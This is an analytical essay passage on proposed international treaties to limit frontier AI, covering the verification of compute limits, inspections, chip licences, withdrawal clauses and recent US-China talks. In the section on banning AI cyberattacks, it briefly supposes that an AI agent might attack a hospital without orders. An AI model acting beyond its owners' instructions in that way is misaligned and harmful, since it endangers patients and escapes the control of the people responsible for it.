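Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s, a cluster small enough to escape monitoring, would need two years to reach 10²⁴ operations, which makes it little use for a banned run. But if training methods became three times as efficient every year, then after three years the same chips could produce an equally capable model in 27 days. Partly for this reason, the draft also restricts research on more efficient training, training across scattered sites and better AI chips.

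Checking a research ban would be much harder than counting chips. Scher and colleagues suggest interviewing researchers, tracking where they work and placing auditors in high-risk organisations. They estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, and that a few hundred people are critical to frontier work. Interviewing that many people is manageable, but a small team with a new idea might need only ordinary computers, which makes AI closer to biology than to uranium enrichment in this respect.

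### Where the borrowed rules change

Scher and colleagues say that precedents show governments can accept a rule, not that the rule will be effective. Some of the rules they borrow also work differently in their draft treaty. They model its challenge inspections on those of the Chemical Weapons Convention, where an inspection goes ahead unless the council blocks it. In their draft, the governing council has to approve each inspection by consensus, and its first members are the United States and China. Either country could therefore veto an inspection of a suspicious site on its own territory.

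Even with the veto, each country would still have its own intelligence services and its inspectors at declared facilities. But challenge inspections matter most for undeclared sites. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could easily find a data centre with 100,000 H100s and could probably find one with 10,000, but they aren't sure about one with 1,000. On the same assumptions as before, 1,000 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁴ operations in 12 days.

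The draft assumes that two states can bring in the rest. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China paused, another country would probably catch up in a couple of years. They therefore want a worldwide treaty and would deny advanced chips to countries that stay out. This might work for some time because the supply chain for chips is so narrow. Taiwan, a vital link in that chain, can't easily sign treaties, but it already accepts IAEA inspections under a three-way arrangement with the agency and the United States, which Scher and colleagues would copy.

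The council's members could amend the treaty by agreement among themselves, while other countries could only make recommendations. Under the NPT, even non-nuclear parties can vote on amendments. But the United States and China would also give up superintelligence, so the ban would apply equally to all parties despite their unequal control over it. The superpowers' proposed reserve of chemical weapons failed partly because it offered other states neither an equal ban nor equal control.

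As a last resort, the draft allows states to sabotage the computers or bomb the data centres of a state that is trying to build superintelligence, and it forbids the parties to retaliate. Scher and colleagues cite the Israeli and American strikes on Iran in June 2025 as a precedent. Those strikes also left inspectors unable to monitor Iran's enriched uranium. Force is even less credible between the two leading powers, since it is hard to imagine the United States bombing a data centre in a country with hundreds of nuclear warheads.

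Whether these weaknesses matter depends on what the two governments believe. If both were convinced that superintelligence would kill everyone, neither would gain much by cheating, and fairly weak inspections might be enough. If neither is convinced, they won't sign. The dangerous case is a government that accepts the risk in general but thinks its own scientists could manage it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will doesn't exist yet and describe a series of smaller steps that could lead to the full treaty.

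Their proposal also gets harder to carry out over time. It focuses on preventing the training of dangerous models because, in August 2025, they didn't think existing models could do much to create a superintelligence. If a model already in use could do the research needed to build one, inspectors would have to monitor what people ask it to do as well as what they train, which would intrude much further into companies' and governments' affairs.

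### Chips for Peace

Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace*, a 2024 Lawfare article, relies more on rewards. The name comes from Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 offer to share civilian nuclear technology, which led to the creation of the IAEA. O'Keefe wants the United States and its allies to regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits of safe AI with countries that would otherwise miss out, and stop outsiders from undercutting these two commitments, partly by controlling exports of advanced chips.

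Existing treaties offer similar rewards. Wasil and colleagues note that the IAEA helps its members with nuclear energy and the OPCW helps its members with peaceful chemistry. Scher and colleagues also reward membership, since only parties to their treaty could own large groups of AI chips.

Sharing a dual-use technology can also spread the capability that the agreement is supposed to contain. India's first nuclear test used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. AI suppliers have a safer option than reactor suppliers did, because they can let a country use chips or models over the internet without handing them over, and cut off access if the country breaks its promises. But this offer is less attractive to governments, because accepting it means depending on a foreign supplier for something their economies may come to rely on.

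O'Keefe's plan assumes that a few allied countries control something everyone else wants. They still largely control the best chips, but they have much less control over models, since any government can download an open-weight model without promising restraint. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, describes Beijing as courting the rest of the world with open-source AI. An American offer has to be worth more than the free alternative, and for many countries it might not be. The plan also starts without China, whose restraint matters more than that of any country the reward is likely to attract.

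### Six layers of verification

Any agreement that limits training needs a way to check what chips are doing. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) split this into two problems. Inspectors have to confirm that a country described its declared computing accurately, and that it isn't doing any large-scale computing it hasn't declared. They consider only work that takes thousands of chips for several months, and propose six ways to check it.

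| Layer | How it would work | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The chip keeps a protected record of what it has run | Basic versions are common, but not secure enough against a state |
| Network taps | A device that both sides trust intercepts data passing between chips and compares it with the declared work | Needs research |
| Sensors | Meters estimate how much work the chips did, and trusted computers repeat part of the declared work | Needs research |
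| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations in return for protection | Could start soon |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | Each state uses its own spies and electronic surveillance | Exists |

The sensors would check the amount of computation a site reports, much as the IAEA checks accounts of nuclear material. Large sites are a problem for both. A cluster of 10,000 H100s can do about 10²⁵ useful operations in a month. If the sensors were accurate to within 5% (an invented figure), the operator could hide 5 × 10²³ operations a month in the margin of error. In two months, that would be enough for a run banned under Scher and colleagues' treaty.

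Baker and colleagues think each complete layer could verify compliance separately, and that several together would compensate for each other's failures. If each layer independently had a 30% chance of catching a violation, all six would catch it 88% of the time, and the three that rely on people would catch it 66% of the time. The 30% is made up, and independence is an optimistic assumption because a security service that frightens staff out of reporting a violation will probably also frighten them into lying in interviews. If staff reporting and interviews always succeeded or failed together, the three layers that rely on people would catch only 51% of violations.

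The layers that are nearly ready are the ones that rely on people. Whistleblowing needs no new technology, but Baker and colleagues say its effectiveness is unclear because it depends on how many people know about the cheating and how loyal they are. Tens of thousands of people worked on the Soviet biological programme before a senior insider exposed it, whereas a secret training run might involve a few hundred.

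Ansari reviewed 20 ways of controlling AI through hardware and found that the tools a treaty most needs, such as chips that securely count their own operations, are the least developed. Physical inspections, power monitoring and cloud companies' billing records are available now. Nvidia's H100 has counters, but engineers designed them for finding faults, and the owner's software can access them. Ansari cites an estimate that secure versions would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years for enough of the world's chips to have them.

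Checking where chips are would be easier. A server sends a coded message to a chip and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby. A few dozen servers could do this worldwide for less than $1 million over several years, according to research that Ansari cites. These checks would help to catch smuggling but would not show what the chips are doing.

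Some people want the chips to enforce the rules as well. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button", drawing on the NPT, the chemical convention and an agreement on export controls. Chips would stop after a set number of operations or need a regularly renewed licence. In one design that Ansari describes, a chip with an expired licence would slow to 1% of its normal speed.

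A system like this could work without diplomats first agreeing that someone had cheated. But whoever issues the licences could switch off another country's AI in an unrelated dispute, and neither the United States nor China would give the other that power. If both had to approve every renewal, either could still shut down the other's chips by refusing to sign.

### Agreements without verification

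On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French company Mistral signed, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The text, reproduced in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), says that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone.

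The signatories promise to have outsiders test models "where appropriate", to alert each other to serious incidents, and to provide ways to shut systems down. They set no deadlines and no common limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA said the document lacked teeth. President Emmanuel Macron gave a firmer account of the talks, saying participants had backed independent public assessments of advanced models and accountability for developers, according to Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities*.

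Breaches of these promises would be hard to identify. A company that released a powerful model without outside testing could say that testing wasn't appropriate. If it hid a serious incident, the others would find out only through a leak or an investigation under some other law. The clearest breach would be a system that its developer couldn't shut down, but by then the danger from the system would matter more than the broken promise.

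The Biological Weapons Convention bans something definite, so Yeltsin could admit that the Soviet programme had violated it. The Paris Call contains no ban that specific. It may still do some good if the signatories get used to sharing alerts, and unlike any of the weapons treaties, it includes companies directly. But it has little influence over the companies and countries that own most of the computing power.

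A more definite kind of unverified agreement would ban certain uses of AI and leave everyone free to build it. Vaynman and Volpe favour this approach for military AI. Scher and colleagues propose a version as an early step, in which the American and Chinese leaders would promise not to be the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals, banks or elections. The Geneva Protocol took the same approach to chemical and biological weapons.

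Such a rule avoids both difficulties the other proposals face. The number of countries with the technology doesn't matter, because each is responsible for how it uses it. Inspectors also don't need to enter a data centre to work out which models are military, because a hospital, for example, will usually notice if someone attacks its computers.

The harder part of enforcing a ban on AI attacks on hospitals is proving who broke it. Investigators would have to trace the attack to a government, which might have used criminals or routed the attack through another country's computers. They would then have to show that AI carried it out, although the harm to patients is the same whether a person or a model wrote the code. A ban on attacking hospitals by any means would be easier to apply because it wouldn't require proof that AI was used. An AI agent might also have attacked without orders, in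 which case its owner could truthfully deny having planned anything.

Naming the attacker can also take years, as it did in Syria. States have tolerated slow justice for ordinary attacks, but a ban on conduct offers much less protection against a model that nobody can control, because building it would itself cause the harm.

### How an agreement would end

Negotiators also have to decide when the limits should end. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined eight earlier agreements and found none that set conditions for ending the treaty once it had achieved its purpose. They mainly cover what happens when a state wants to leave early. This gap matters more for AI because most people who want limits on training also want them to be temporary.

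Finke imagines that China and the members of NATO have agreed to cap the size of training runs, while some less capable countries stay outside. The cap should rise once AI is safe enough, but "safe enough" is hard to define. Governments could let a panel of experts decide, but the panel might disagree with them about which risks matter. They could wait for a period without serious AI accidents, but somebody who wanted to keep the cap could cause one on purpose. A fixed expiry date is easy to verify, but developers who expect the cap to lapse can spend the last year preparing for the biggest run they can afford.

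Under Finke's proposal, the cap would last five years, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing it. If the parties couldn't agree on those conditions, they could extend the cap for two years or let the agreement end. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer also left the hard details until later, but it imposed no binding cuts in the meantime, whereas Finke's cap would apply from the start.

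By Ansari's figures, secure counters would take at least five and a half years to develop and spread, so the five-year first term would end before most chips could help to verify the agreement. The parties would have to rely on less certain evidence, such as inspections and intelligence, when deciding whether to renew it.

A party could leave earlier, with four months' notice, if extraordinary events threatened its interests. Finke bases the notice period on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement, starting far behind, gets enough chips for a training run at the cap and starts building a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so a party that gave notice the day construction began would be free to train larger models just as the outsider finished building.

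In practice the party might not notice the construction on the first day. If it took two months to notice, the outsider could train for two months before the notice ran out. That might not be disastrous, because the party would already have the data centres and experienced staff that the outsider lacked. Finke says that if no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up, the agreement should have no withdrawal clause at all.

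The right notice period also depends on the size of the cap. Finke assumes a cap so high that reaching it takes a large American data centre. Under Scher and colleagues' much lower limit, an outsider could complete a banned run on 1,000 chips in less than two weeks, and might not have to build anything first. Four months' notice would then be far too long for members to keep up with the outsider.

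Scher and colleagues would instead cut off the outsider's chips and, as a last resort, attack its data centres, so that members don't need to leave. A member that still wanted to withdraw would have to give 12 months' notice and first surrender or disable its large clusters and chipmaking equipment. They say they found little precedent for this. The United States and China seem unlikely to sign such an agreement, since governments normally want a right to withdraw so that they can use whatever the treaty restricts. Finke's clause is easier to accept, but under it either power could face an unrestricted rival within four months.

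### What governments have done

The United States and China held their first AI dialogue in September 2026, while President Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails, according to Roytburg. Xi Jinping visited Washington that month and told Trump that the two countries could work together to prevent the misuse of AI, according to the Chinese account reported in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026). The two governments then announced regular talks and a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

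The White House calls its talks with China the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese government calls them the AI Dialogue, according to announcements quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI, so the White House had not agreed to discuss the kind of system that Scher and colleagues want to ban. A treaty on superintelligence would need to define the word carefully.

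An incident channel is a small but sensible step. If an AI agent from one country broke into the other's power grid, officials could at least ask whether somebody had ordered it. Scher and colleagues had listed hotlines between the two governments among the measures that could start immediately. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, and took another nine years to agree on SALT I. Analysts who spoke to ABC News for *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) thought the countries shared a risk but competition still loomed over the talks.

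Trump's tone had changed by November. After meeting Xi again in Shenzhen, he said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary, but gave no details (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). According to the Chinese account, AI should remain "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement.

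If the Shenzhen agreement is real, it is a rule about conduct. It goes further than the two countries' 2024 agreement on keeping AI from controlling nuclear weapons, but neither side has said how it would verify the other's compliance. An outsider watching a missile launch can't tell whether an officer considered the decision carefully or just followed a computer's instruction.

On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). That would be very fast by the standards of arms control. A general framework could be quicker to write because it needn't contain a cap or define a training run, but independent overseers would need something specific to check. The UN also can't impose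 such a system on the United States and China, the two countries that matter most, because both have vetoes in the Security Council.
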